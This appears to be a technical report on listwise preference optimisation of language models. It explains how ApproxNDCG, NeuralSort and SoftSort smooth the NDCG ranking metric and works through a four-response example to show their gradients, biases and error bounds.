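# Differentiable sorting relaxations as NDCG surrogates for preference optimisation of language models

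## Ranked responses, model scores and the NDCG metric

Preference optimisation is the stage of training in which a language model learns from judgements about which responses to a prompt are better than others. Most methods learn from pairs of responses, where a judge preferred one to the other. Some datasets contain longer lists, which a developer can use to train the model so that its own scores put the whole list in the right order. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a metric from research on search engines, is a common measure of how well a list is ordered.

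NDCG depends on the scores only through the order they produce when sorted. A small change to one score usually leaves that order unchanged, so NDCG stays the same and gradient descent has no slope to follow. A differentiable sorting relaxation replaces the sort, or the ranks it produces, with a smooth function of the scores. This gives a smooth surrogate for NDCG, which the developer optimises instead in the hope that NDCG will rise too.

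### Lists of labelled responses

*LiPO* (Liu, Qin et al., 2024) sets out the data format that later work on NDCG has adopted. Each record holds a prompt $x$, a list of $K$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_K$, and a label $\psi_j$ between 0 and 1 for each response, with higher labels for better responses. The data are offline, meaning that they exist before training starts and the model adds no responses during training. Lists are easy to collect because a person who has read a long prompt can judge several responses to it with little extra effort, and sampling several responses from one prompt is efficient.

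The labels may come from people or from a reward model, a separate network that predicts human judgements. Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt, used a reward model to compare them in pairs, and took each response's average probability of winning as its label. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, also used lists of eight. They scored a larger pool with a reward model, kept the two best and two worst responses, and drew the other four at random from the rest. In both cases a perfect ordering is one that agrees with a reward model, so the labels include that model's mistakes.

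### Two ways to score a response

Sorting the responses requires a score for each one. The score is computed from the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ that the trained model assigns to the response. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (word fragments generated one at a time), so its logarithm is a sum over tokens.

The reference-relative score compares this probability with the one from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training:

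$$s_j = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x)}$$

A positive score means training has made the response more likely than it was. The multiplier $\beta$ scales the differences between scores, which matters a lot when the scores are used with a temperature.

This score comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced the pairwise method DPO. They started from the standard aim of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximise a reward while paying a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting away from the reference model. The best possible model for that aim has a closed form, and solving it for the reward gives

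$$r(x, y_j) = s_j + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, and estimating it takes a lot of compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. It also doesn't affect sorting, because adding the same constant to all $K$ scores doesn't change their order.

For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the DPO loss is

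$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(s_w - s_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

averaged over the dataset. There is no separate penalty for drift. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the constraint is implicit in the reference model. The loss is smooth in both scores and its slope never reaches zero. If the preferred response trails by 0.3 the loss is 0.85, and if it leads by 0.3 the loss is 0.55 and widening the lead would lower it further (worked here).

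Liu and colleagues show that DPO is the case $K = 2$ of a loss that sums the same logistic term over every pair in a list. One objection to using this loss is that it can be low while the order is wrong. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, three responses, listed from best to worst, have scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6. The average pair loss is 0.662, below the loss for a tied pair ($\log 2 \approx 0.693$), even though the last two responses are in the wrong order. The example shows that a comfortable lead in one pair can make up for an error in another. A low enough average would still guarantee the right order, though. Here, an average below about 0.231 would be enough, because then no single pair's loss could reach 0.693 (calculated for this report).

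Another objection is that a loss built only on which response beats which ignores the gaps between labels. As Liu and colleagues point out, it treats a list labelled 0.99, 0.50, 0.01 exactly like one labelled 0.51, 0.50, 0.49, even though the labels in the second list are so close that their order hardly matters.

The length-normalised score needs no reference model. It is the average log-probability per token:

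$$s_j = \frac{1}{|y_j|} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)$$

where $|y_j|$ is the number of tokens. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed it for pairwise training, with a multiplier $\beta$ in front. They divide by length because a sum of log-probabilities tends to fall as a response gets longer. If the preferred response is the longer one, training on the sum has to inflate its probability to make up for the length. When they took the division out, the model drifted towards longer and worse text.

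The two scores can order responses differently. Suppose a response of 100 tokens has a log-probability of −50 under the trained model and −60 under the reference model, while a response of 50 tokens has −20 under both. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reference-relative scores are 1 and 0, so the longer response ranks first. The length-normalised scores are −0.5 and −0.4, which reverses the order. In models trained with DPO, Meng and colleagues found that the order given by the reference-relative score matched the order by average log-probability for only about half of the training pairs. They regard this as a flaw in the reference-relative score, since the reference model isn't used to generate text. A perfect NDCG is therefore perfect only for the score used to rank the responses. The NDCG studies of Liu and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues both use the reference-relative score.

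### Gain, discount and NDCG

Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*, built the metric on two observations about people reading search results. Highly relevant documents are worth more than marginal ones, and a document far down the list is worth less because the reader may never get to it. So each item contributes a gain that depends on its label, multiplied by a discount that depends on its rank. The usual choices now are

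$$G_j = 2^{\psi_j} - 1, \qquad D(i) = \frac{1}{\log_2(1 + i)}$$

The discounts for ranks 1 to 4 are 1, 0.631, 0.5 and 0.431. (Liu and colleagues write $D$ for the logarithm itself and divide by it, which comes to the same thing.)

Sort the responses by score, highest first, and let $G_{(i)}$ be the gain of the response that lands at rank $i$. Discounted cumulative gain over the top $k$ ranks is

$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} G_{(i)}\, D(i)$$

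The ideal DCG, $\text{IDCG@}k$, is the same sum with the responses sorted by label instead, and it is the largest value that any order can reach. Then

$$\text{NDCG@}k = \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{IDCG@}k}$$

Without a cut-off, NDCG means the case $k = K$.

One small list will serve as the running example. Responses A, B, C and D have gains 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the model gives them scores of 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 and −0.1. (Gains above 1 cannot arise from labels between 0 and 1, but multiplying every gain by the same constant does not change NDCG, so whole numbers do no harm.) Sorting by score gives B, A, C, D, with the best two responses swapped. All figures for this list are worked here:

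$$\text{DCG} = 2(1) + 3(0.631) + 1(0.5) + 0(0.431) = 4.393$$

$$\text{IDCG} = 3(1) + 2(0.631) + 1(0.5) + 0(0.431) = 4.762$$

NDCG is therefore 4.393/4.762, or about 0.92.

That score is less impressive than it sounds, because the worst possible order, D, C, B, A, still has an NDCG of 0.61, and the average over all 24 orders is 0.81. On a short list with these discounts, NDCG uses only the upper part of its scale. Long lists have a related problem. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013) proves that with the logarithmic discount, NDCG tends to 1 as the number of items grows, whatever the ranking function. The same paper shows that NDCG can still consistently distinguish substantially different ranking functions. This is reassuring for search engines, but the result concerns growing lists and reveals little about lists of eight.

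Järvelin and Kekäläinen used the raw relevance grade as the gain and divided it by the logarithm of the rank, starting only at the rank equal to the logarithm's base. With base 2, neither of the first two ranks is discounted, so swapping A and B would not change the score. The modern form with $1 + i$ leaves only the first rank undiscounted. That emphasis on the top response is arguably right for a language model, but the original argument for it does not transfer, because nobody reads down a list of eight sampled responses. The discount is better understood as a decision to care most about which response comes first.

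The gain addresses the objection about labels by making NDCG depend on the label values as well as their order. When the top two responses are swapped in each of the two lists from Liu and colleagues, NDCG falls from 1 to 0.83 for the labels 0.99, 0.50, 0.01, but only to 0.996 for 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 (calculated for this report).

### Why NDCG gives no gradient

Keep the scores of B, C and D fixed and move A's score from low to high.

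| A's score | Order | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| below −0.1 | B, C, D, A | 0.824 |
| −0.1 to 0.2 | B, C, A, D | 0.868 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | B, A, C, D | 0.922 |
| above 0.8 | A, B, C, D | 1.000 |

NDCG is a step function of A's score. Raising the score from 0.5 to 0.79 brings the model much closer to the right order, but NDCG stays at 0.922 and jumps to 1 only just past 0.8. The derivative with respect to A's score is zero on every step and undefined at the jumps. In *NeuralNDCG*, Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski (2021) plot the same kind of function for a list of five items and note that the derivatives of such metrics are zero or undefined everywhere.

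Training uses the derivative of the metric with respect to the scores, multiplied by the derivative of the scores with respect to the model's parameters. The scores can be differentiated because log-probabilities are smooth functions of the parameters. But the metric's derivative with respect to the scores is zero almost everywhere, so the product is zero too. Scores measured relative to a reference model cause a problem from the start, because the model being trained normally begins identical to the reference model, so every score is exactly zero and all the responses tie.

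LiPO-λ, the method that Liu and colleagues favour, uses NDCG without differentiating it. It multiplies the logistic loss for each pair by a weight, which is $|G_i - G_j|$ times the difference between the discounts at the two responses' current ranks. This weight is the size of the change in DCG if the two responses swapped places. For A and B it is 0.369, and dividing by the ideal DCG gives 0.078, the height of the last jump in the table. The gradient comes from the logistic loss and the metric is used only for the weight, whereas a differentiable surrogate for NDCG has a gradient of its own.

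### The sort as a matrix

There are two useful ways of writing NDCG, and each exposes a different place to put the smoothing. Qin, Liu and Li (2009), in *A general approximation framework for direct optimization of information retrieval measures*, sum over the items instead of over the ranks:

$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{1}{\text{IDCG}} \sum_{j=1}^{K} G_j\, D(r_j), \qquad r_j = 1 + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathbf{1}\{s_i > s_j\}$$

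Here $r_j$ is the rank of response $j$, which is one more than the number of responses that score higher. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In this form the gains are constants and the discount is a smooth function of the rank, so the only discontinuities come from the indicators. Replacing them with smooth functions makes the whole expression differentiable. ApproxNDCG, the method of Qin and colleagues, replaces each indicator with a sigmoid.

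The other way is to write the sort as a permutation matrix $P$, with one row for each rank and one column for each response. Entry $(i, j)$ is 1 if response $j$ occupies rank $i$ and 0 if it does not. With the columns in the order A, B, C, D, the example gives

$$P\,G = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 2 \\ 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 3 \\ 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

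which lists the gains in the model's order. Multiplying by the row of discounts $D^{\top} = (1,\ 0.631,\ 0.5,\ 0.431)$ gives the DCG, so that

$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{D^{\top} P\, G}{\text{IDCG}}$$

The scores enter only through $P$, and $P$ changes only when two responses trade places.

Smoothing the permutation matrix means letting its entries take values between 0 and 1. In the resulting soft permutation matrix, entry $(i, j)$ is the degree to which response $j$ occupies rank $i$. *Stochastic Optimization of Sorting Networks via Continuous Relaxations* (2019) and other work on sorting call a matrix doubly stochastic if its entries are non-negative and its rows and columns each sum to one. A true permutation matrix is a special case. Some relaxations always produce a doubly stochastic matrix, while others produce one that is only row-stochastic, meaning that its columns need not sum to one.

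Suppose A occupies rank 1 with weight $p$ and rank 2 with weight $1 - p$, and B takes the remaining weight at each rank. NDCG is then $0.922 + 0.078p$ (calculated here). If $p$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as A's score overtakes B's, NDCG also rises smoothly instead of jumping, and raising A's score from 0.5 to 0.79 now produces a visible gain. A temperature $\tau$ sets the range of scores over which this rise occurs. When $\tau$ is near zero, the surrogate reproduces the steps of the true NDCG, provided no scores are tied. Higher values spread the slope over a wider range of scores but move the surrogate further from the true NDCG.

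## ApproxNDCG: replacing each rank by a sum of sigmoids

ApproxNDCG smooths the ranks and leaves the rest of NDCG alone. A response's exact rank is one plus the number of responses that outscore it. Qin and colleagues replace each of those 0/1 comparisons with a sigmoid, which climbs gradually from 0 to 1 as $s_i$ passes $s_j$, and the count becomes a soft rank:

$$\hat r_j = 1 + \sum_{i \neq j} \sigma\big(\alpha(s_i - s_j)\big)$$

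Putting the soft rank into the discount gives the surrogate:

$$\text{ApproxNDCG} = \frac{1}{\text{IDCG}} \sum_{j=1}^{K} G_j\, D(\hat r_j)$$

The training loss is the negative of this, or one minus it. Some implementations, such as Lightning IR's *Source code for lightning_ir.loss.approximate*, use the temperature $\tau = 1/\alpha$ instead of the steepness $\alpha$.

The steepness $\alpha$ sets how large a score gap must be before the sigmoid is close to a yes-or-no comparison. Two tied responses each add half a rank to the other. At a gap of $3/\alpha$, the sigmoid is 0.95, so the higher-scored response adds nearly a full rank to the lower-scored one. The two sigmoids for any pair sum to one, so the soft ranks always have the same total as the true ranks, which is 10 for a list of four (worked here).

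### The four responses at two settings

In the running example, the scores are 0.3 apart and the model ranks the best two responses in the wrong order. The soft ranks below and all other figures for this list were calculated for this report.

| Response | Gain | Score | True rank | Soft rank, α = 2 | Soft rank, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.73 | 1.05 |
| A | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
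| C | 1 | 0.2 | 3 | 2.77 | 3.00 |
| D | 0 | −0.1 | 4 | 3.27 | 3.95 |

For example, A's soft rank at $\alpha = 10$ is $1 + \sigma(3) + \sigma(-3) + \sigma(-6)$, where the three sigmoids compare A with B, C and D. At $\alpha = 2$, the soft ranks cluster near the middle of the list, and the surrogate is 0.772 while the true NDCG is 0.922, a surrogate bias of −0.150. At $\alpha = 10$, the surrogate is 0.908 and the bias is −0.015.

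Both biases are negative because the discount falls steeply at first and then levels off. Two responses that share rank 1.5 get a discount of 0.756 each, whereas ranks 1 and 2 average 0.815. So blurring the ranks at the top of the list tends to lower the surrogate. If all four scores are tied, as they are when training starts with reference-relative scores, every soft rank is 2.5 and the surrogate is 0.697, well below the true NDCG's average of 0.81 over all 24 orders.

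### The gradient with respect to one score

Changing the score $s_m$ moves the soft rank of response $m$ and also the soft ranks of all the others. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{ApproxNDCG}}{\partial s_m} = \frac{1}{\text{IDCG}} \sum_{j=1}^{K} G_j\, D'(\hat r_j)\, \frac{\partial \hat r_j}{\partial s_m}$$

The slope of the discount is

$$D'(r) = -\frac{1}{\ln 2\,(1 + r)\,\big(\log_2(1 + r)\big)^2}$$

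It is negative because a larger rank number means a smaller discount. (The appendix of Qin and colleagues prints the $\ln 2$ in the numerator. The slip multiplies the whole gradient by 0.48 and does not change its direction.)

For the slope of the soft ranks, write $w_{mj} = \sigma(z)(1 - \sigma(z))$ with $z = \alpha(s_m - s_j)$, which is the slope of the sigmoid that compares the two responses. Raising $s_m$ pushes each other response $j$ down the list at the rate $\alpha w_{mj}$, and it lifts response $m$ by the sum of all those amounts. Collecting the terms pair by pair gives a more readable form (derived here):

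$$\frac{\partial\, \text{ApproxNDCG}}{\partial s_m} = \frac{\alpha}{\text{IDCG}} \sum_{j \neq m} w_{mj}\,(q_m - q_j), \qquad q_j = G_j\,|D'(\hat r_j)|$$

The factor $\alpha/\text{IDCG}$ sets the overall size. The weight $w_{mj}$ peaks at 1/4 when the two scores are tied and falls towards zero as they separate. The quantity $q_j$ is the DCG that response $j$ would gain per rank climbed, so the bracket compares the DCG response $m$ gains by moving up with the DCG response $j$ loses by moving down.

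That bracket need not favour the better response. At $\alpha = 10$, $q$ is 0.57 for A and 1.31 for B, because B has the smaller gain but sits near rank 1, where the discount is steepest. The derivative is −0.021 with respect to A's score and +0.077 with respect to B's, so a gradient step on the scores would push A down and B up, away from the right order. Raising A's score from 0.5 first lowers the surrogate from 0.908 to about 0.892, then raises it towards 1. At $\alpha = 2$, the derivatives are +0.066 for A and +0.059 for B, so both scores rise and A slowly catches up.

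The dip also occurs with other numbers. Suppose two responses have soft ranks close to 1 and 2, and the rest of the list is too far away to matter. The gradient raises the lower response only if its gain is more than about 3.8 times that of the higher one (calculated for this report). If the lower response has a label of 1, the higher one's label must be below 0.34 for this to happen. ApproxNDCG with a steep sigmoid can therefore settle into an order that puts a fairly good response above a better one.

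Tied scores are a much better starting point. All the soft ranks are equal, every weight is 1/4, and the gradient reduces to a positive constant times the difference between a response's gain and the list's average gain (derived here). Training therefore raises the scores of responses with above-average gain, the best fastest, and lowers the scores of those below average. A language model trained on reference-relative scores starts with tied scores. It can still fall into the trap later, because responses share parameters and the responses to some prompts will drift into a wrong order while the model learns from other prompts.

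Qin and colleagues point out that NDCG itself has many local optima, that an accurate approximation inherits them, and that training should therefore use a global search. They restarted training from random parameters and kept the best run. On one part of a medical search dataset, with $\alpha = 300$, the training NDCG@5 was 0.479 after a single start and 0.507 after 100. With $\alpha = 50$, it rose only from 0.482 to 0.483. Of the three settings they tried, $\alpha = 300$ was the steepest, and it gave the worst result with one start and the best with 100. Fine-tuning a large language model a hundred times from random parameters is impractical, so their other suggestion, to start from a model already trained with a more robust ranking method, is more relevant here.

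### How far the surrogate can be from NDCG

Qin and colleagues also prove a bound on the error. Let $\delta$ be the smallest gap between any two scores in the list, and assume there are no ties. Then the largest error in any soft rank satisfies

$$\varepsilon = \max_j |\hat r_j - r_j| < \frac{K - 1}{e^{\alpha\delta} + 1}$$

and the error in the surrogate satisfies

$$|\text{ApproxNDCG} - \text{NDCG}| < \frac{\varepsilon}{2 \ln 2}$$

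The first bound holds because each of the $K - 1$ sigmoids differs from the 0 or 1 it replaces by at most $1/(e^{\alpha\delta} + 1)$. The second holds because the logarithm changes slowly when its argument is at least 2.

For the running example at $\alpha = 10$, the first bound allows a rank error of up to 0.142, while the actual maximum is 0.050. The combined bounds allow an NDCG error of up to 0.103, about seven times the actual error. At $\alpha = 2$ the combined bound is 0.77, which is almost uninformative because NDCG lies between 0 and 1.

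The bound depends on the steepness and the smallest gap only through their product $\alpha\delta$, so an $\alpha$ that is accurate for widely spaced scores can be very inaccurate for closely spaced ones. With a language model, the gap depends on the multiplier $\beta$. The bound also shows that accuracy improves as $\alpha$ rises, so the appendix of Zhao and colleagues is wrong to state that ApproxNDCG becomes less accurate as $\alpha$ increases.

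### Counting only the top k

NDCG@$k$ needs one more smooth function, because it drops every response ranked below $k$. In the form that sums over responses, this adds a factor $\mathbf{1}\{r_j \le k\}$, which has a jump of its own. Qin and colleagues replace it with another sigmoid:

$$\mathbf{1}\{r_j \le k\} \approx \sigma\big(\gamma(k + 0.5 - \hat r_j)\big)$$

$\gamma$ is a second steepness parameter (they call it $\beta$, which already has another meaning here). The 0.5 puts the sigmoid's midpoint halfway between ranks $k$ and $k + 1$. Without it, a response exactly at rank $k$ would count for only half. In the example, with $k = 2$ and $\alpha = \gamma = 10$, A at soft rank 2.00 keeps 99% of its contribution and C at 3.00 keeps 1%.

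*Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) gives a version for language models without this factor. It sums over the $k$ responses with the highest labels, wherever the model ranks them, so the two versions differ when $k$ is smaller than $K$. By default the paper uses the whole list, which makes them equal.

### From a neglected method to a strong baseline

Qin and colleagues' original experiments trained linear ranking models on the same medical dataset, which has 106 queries with about 150 documents each. ApproxNDCG reached an NDCG@1 of 0.577, compared with 0.533 for the best of four earlier methods. The lead was much smaller over the full list, at 0.668 against 0.664. ApproxNDCG compares every pair of documents once, and computing its gradients for all training queries took under half a second. SoftRank, which smooths NDCG by adding random noise to the scores, took about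 ten seconds. Eight responses form only 28 pairs, so the compute needed is trivial compared with running a language model.

Few researchers used the method for most of the next decade. In *Revisiting Approximate Metric Optimization in the Age of Deep Neural Networks*, Bruch, Zoghi and colleagues (2019) attributed this to timing, because the strongest rankers of the period were ensembles of decision trees, whose training could make little use of a differentiable metric. Neural networks can use one directly, so the Google group tested ApproxNDCG as the loss for a feedforward network.

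They used two public datasets of search results with relevance grades from 0 to 4. Web30K has roughly 30,000 queries with an average of 120 documents each, and Yahoo Set 1 has about as many queries with an average of 24. They first varied $\alpha$ from 1 to 200 in a network with one hidden layer. Ranking quality was best at intermediate values, with no statistically significant difference between 5, 10, 20 and 40, so they chose 10. Deeper and wider networks improved NDCG@5 and NDCG@10, but not NDCG@1.

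The table gives test results as percentages, averaged over ten runs. RankNet is the pairwise logistic loss, the same form that DPO uses. ListMLE maximises the likelihood of the whole correct order. LambdaMART is the leading tree method, and the table includes an older implementation (RankLib) and a newer one (LightGBM).

| Model | Web30K NDCG@1 | Web30K NDCG@5 | Web30K NDCG@10 | Yahoo NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
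| ListMLE, neural network | 41.90 | 42.56 | 44.91 | not given |
| RankNet, neural network | 42.18 | 43.23 | 45.70 | not given |
| LambdaMART, RankLib | 45.35 | 44.59 | 46.46 | 70.27 |
| ApproxNDCG, neural network | 46.64 | 45.38 | 47.31 | 72.32 |
| LambdaMART, LightGBM | 50.33 | 49.20 | 51.05 | 74.16 |

The comparison with RankNet is the most useful one for preference optimisation, because the network is the same and only the loss differs. ApproxNDCG beats RankNet by about two points at NDCG@5 and more than four at NDCG@1. Some of that lead may come from tuning, since Bruch and colleagues chose the network and its settings for ApproxNDCG and then reused them for the two rival losses. ApproxNDCG trails the better tree implementation by nearly four points on Web30K. A tutorial from the same year, *TF Ranking ICTIR 2019* (2019), cites the paper and still describes the best LambdaMART as the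 most competitive method on public datasets. The study nevertheless revived ApproxNDCG as a loss for neural networks, and the code went into Google's TensorFlow Ranking library.

Later comparisons disagree about how well ApproxNDCG does against other differentiable losses. In *SmoothI*, Thonet, Cinar and colleagues (2021) compared their own smooth approximation of NDCG with ApproxNDCG and SoftSort, a relaxation of the sort itself, on four datasets with one shared network. On Web30K, their method had an NDCG@5 of 0.530, ApproxNDCG had 0.523, and SoftSort had 0.500. ApproxNDCG also beat SoftSort at NDCG@5 on the other three datasets. However, the comparison favoured ApproxNDCG over SoftSort, because they trained versions of ApproxNDCG for several metrics and reported the best results, while they trained SoftSort only for NDCG. By contrast, Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski found that their sort-based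 NeuralNDCG beat ApproxNDCG on Web30K and on Istella, another search dataset. Each group's own method did best, so the safest conclusion is that a tuned ApproxNDCG is a strong baseline.

### Do the rank errors add up?

Zhao and colleagues found ApproxNDCG disappointing on language models, and their 2024 version suggests two possible reasons. One is that the soft rank is only an approximation, so its errors accumulate. (The appendix on ApproxNDCG in the published 2025 version no longer offers either explanation.)

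Each soft rank is a sum of $K - 1$ approximations, so the bound on its error grows linearly with the length of the list. Qin and colleagues point out that the bound also shrinks exponentially with $\alpha$. In their example, with five documents, a smallest score gap of 0.067 and $\alpha = 100$, the rank error is at most 0.005. For 1,000 documents with the same smallest gap, doubling $\alpha$ to 200 reduces the bound to 0.0014.

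The errors also partly cancel. A response above $j$ contributes slightly less than one to its soft rank, and a response below contributes slightly more than zero. At $\alpha = 10$, A's soft rank loses 0.047 because B is not counted as fully above it, and gains 0.047 because C is not counted as fully below it. The errors don't cancel at the two ends of the list, where they all have the same sign, and the discount is most sensitive to rank at the top. But extending the example to eight responses with the same spacing leaves the top response's error at 0.050, because the extra responses' scores are too far from the top score to add a noticeable amount (calculated for this report). Accumulated error therefore seems unlikely to be the problem for lists of eight, unless the scores are close together. In that case a larger $\alpha$ would fix the accuracy but bring in the other problem that Zhao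 and colleagues raise.

### Do the sigmoids saturate?

A sigmoid is nearly flat away from its centre, so a pair whose scores are far apart has almost no gradient. This does no harm when the pair is in the right order. When a bad response outscores a good one, however, ApproxNDCG can correct a small gap but does little about a large one. With a gap of 0.6 and $\alpha = 10$, the weight $w$ is 0.0025, about 1% of its maximum. For the logistic loss in DPO, the size of the slope never falls below one half for a pair in the wrong order (worked here).

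The usual response is to choose a moderate steepness. Bruch and colleagues attribute the poor results at large $\alpha$ to vanishing gradients, and *Self-Attentive Document Interaction Networks for Permutation Equivariant Ranking* (2019) likewise warns that a larger value brings the soft ranks closer to the true ones but makes the loss harder to optimise. Results are flat for $\alpha$ between 5 and 40, which suggests that the choice need not be precise. However, Bruch and colleagues found that range with networks that could learn to spread their scores out or draw them together to suit the loss. A language model's scores start tied, so no sigmoid is saturated, and how soon they leave the useful range depends on their scale as well as on $\alpha$.

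*Large-scale Stochastic Optimization of NDCG Surrogates for Deep Learning with Provable Convergence* (2022) replaces the sigmoid with a squared hinge, $\max(0,\ s_i - s_j + c)^2$, where $c$ is a margin. This function gets steeper as a pair gets further out of order. With a margin of at least 1, it is never smaller than the 0/1 comparison, so the resulting surrogate is a lower bound on NDCG. The discount still flattens as the estimated rank grows, but the gradient on a badly placed response now shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the score gap, up to a logarithmic factor, instead of exponentially (derived here). However, a single badly misplaced pair can push the estimated rank far beyond $K$, so it is no longer a rank in the ordinary sense.

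## NeuralSort and SoftSort: replacing the sort by a softmax for each rank

ApproxNDCG gives every response a soft rank between 1 and $K$, which need not be an integer. NeuralSort and SoftSort keep the ranks as integers and spread each rank across the responses using weights. For each rank, both methods compute a number $z_j$ (a logit) for every response $j$, highest for the response that belongs at that rank. A softmax then turns the logits into positive weights that sum to one, with the weight on response $j$ proportional to $e^{z_j}$. The weights for all $K$ ranks form the rows of a soft permutation matrix. Because the ranks are still integers, the discounts keep their exact values.

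### From sums of top scores to NeuralSort

For rank 1, the scores themselves can serve as logits, because the top response has the highest score. It is less obvious what number would be highest for the third-best response. Grover, Wang and colleagues, who proposed NeuralSort in *Stochastic Optimization of Sorting Networks via Continuous Relaxations*, found one by starting from a known identity for the sum of the $i$ largest scores. With $s_{(m)}$ for the $m$-th largest score, it reads

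$$\sum_{m=1}^{i} s_{(m)} = \min_{\lambda} \Big[\, i\lambda + \sum_{j=1}^{K} \max(s_j - \lambda,\ 0) \Big]$$

Each score is at most $\lambda$ plus its excess over $\lambda$, so the bracket is never smaller than the sum on the left. The two are equal when $\lambda$ is the $i$-th largest score. In the running example the scores are 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, and the top two add up to 1.3. Setting $\lambda = 0.8$ gives 1.6, while setting it to the second-largest score, 0.5, gives 1.3, as does any other value between 0.2 and 0.5.

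The minimum therefore locates the second-largest score only to within an interval that has this score at its upper end. Applying the identity to the negated scores produces another expression, whose minimum covers the interval with the same score at its lower end. The two intervals share a single point, so the sum of the two expressions has its minimum exactly at $s_{(i)}$. In that sum the two kinds of excess combine into absolute distances:

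$$s_{(i)} = \arg\min_{\lambda} f_i(\lambda), \qquad f_i(\lambda) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} |s_k - \lambda| - (K + 1 - 2i)\,\lambda$$

For the middle rank of an odd-length list, the last term vanishes and $f_i$ is the total distance from $\lambda$ to the scores, which is smallest at the median. For ranks above the middle, the last term lowers $f_i$ as $\lambda$ increases, which moves the minimum to a higher score.

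The logits for rank $i$ are the values of $-f_i$ at the responses' own scores, divided by the temperature. Let $A_s$ be the $K \times K$ matrix of absolute score differences $|s_j - s_k|$ and $\mathbf{1}$ a column of ones, so that $A_s\mathbf{1}$ lists each response's total distance from the others. Row $i$ of the NeuralSort matrix is then

$$\hat P_{i,\cdot} = \text{softmax}\left[\frac{(K + 1 - 2i)\,s - A_s\mathbf{1}}{\tau}\right]$$

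For rank 2 in the example, the values before division by $\tau$ are −0.7 for A, −1.0 for B and C, and −1.9 for D (calculated here). A correctly has the highest value. Zhao and colleagues apply this formula unchanged to a language model's scores.

Grover and colleagues call the result a unimodal row-stochastic matrix, where "unimodal" means that each row has its largest entry in a different column. Taking the response with the largest entry in each row therefore recovers the exact sort at any temperature, provided no scores are tied. This is not guaranteed for a doubly stochastic matrix, because two of its rows can have their largest entries in the same column. However, the columns of a NeuralSort matrix need not sum to one, which affects the NDCG computed from it.

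### SoftSort

In *SoftSort* (2020), Prillo and Eisenschlos get rid of the identity. They sort the scores in the ordinary way and then weight each response by how close its score is to the one at rank $i$:

$$\hat P_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(-|s_{(i)} - s_j|/\tau\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\left(-|s_{(i)} - s_k|/\tau\right)}$$

SoftSort can use a sort inside its replacement for sorting because it needs only the sorted values, which change continuously with the scores. When one response overtakes another for the highest score, the identity of the top response changes abruptly, but the highest score itself does not jump.

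The first row is an ordinary softmax of the scores. The matrix is also unimodal and row-stochastic. The short proof is that the response at rank $i$ is at distance zero from $s_{(i)}$ and every other response is further away. The same proof works for other measures of distance, such as the squared difference.

### How the two formulas differ

The function $f_i$ is piecewise linear. Its slope is +1 just above $s_{(i)}$ and −1 just below, and as $\lambda$ moves away from $s_{(i)}$, the slope gets steeper by 2 at each score it passes. So in row $i$, the correct response's logit exceeds its neighbour's by the gap between their scores, divided by $\tau$. The next gap counts three times, the one after it five times, and so on, whereas SoftSort counts every gap once.

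If all neighbouring scores are a distance $d$ apart, NeuralSort's lead over a response $m$ places away is $(1 + 3 + \dots + (2m-1))\,d/\tau = m^2 d/\tau$. Relative to the correct response, the weights are therefore

$$\text{NeuralSort: } e^{-dm^2/\tau}, \qquad \text{SoftSort: } e^{-dm/\tau}$$

Prillo and Eisenschlos reach the same result by algebra. They describe the NeuralSort weights as a Gaussian curve and the SoftSort weights as a Laplace curve, which has a sharper peak and longer tails.

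The running example has equal gaps of $d = 0.3$, so at $\tau = 0.3$ the relative weights at distances of one, two and three places are 0.368, 0.018 and 0.0001 for NeuralSort, and 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050 for SoftSort. With the columns in the order A, B, C, D, the matrices are (worked here)

$$\hat P_{\text{NeuralSort}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.265 & 0.721 & 0.013 & 0.000 \\ 0.570 & 0.210 & 0.210 & 0.010 \\ 0.210 & 0.010 & 0.570 & 0.210 \\ 0.013 & 0.000 & 0.265 & 0.721 \end{pmatrix}$$

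$$\hat P_{\text{SoftSort}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.237 & 0.644 & 0.087 & 0.032 \\ 0.534 & 0.197 & 0.197 & 0.072 \\ 0.197 & 0.072 & 0.534 & 0.197 \\ 0.087 & 0.032 & 0.237 & 0.644 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices rank B first, A second, C third and D fourth. SoftSort gives D, the worst response, 3% of the weight for the top rank, while NeuralSort gives it about 0.01%.

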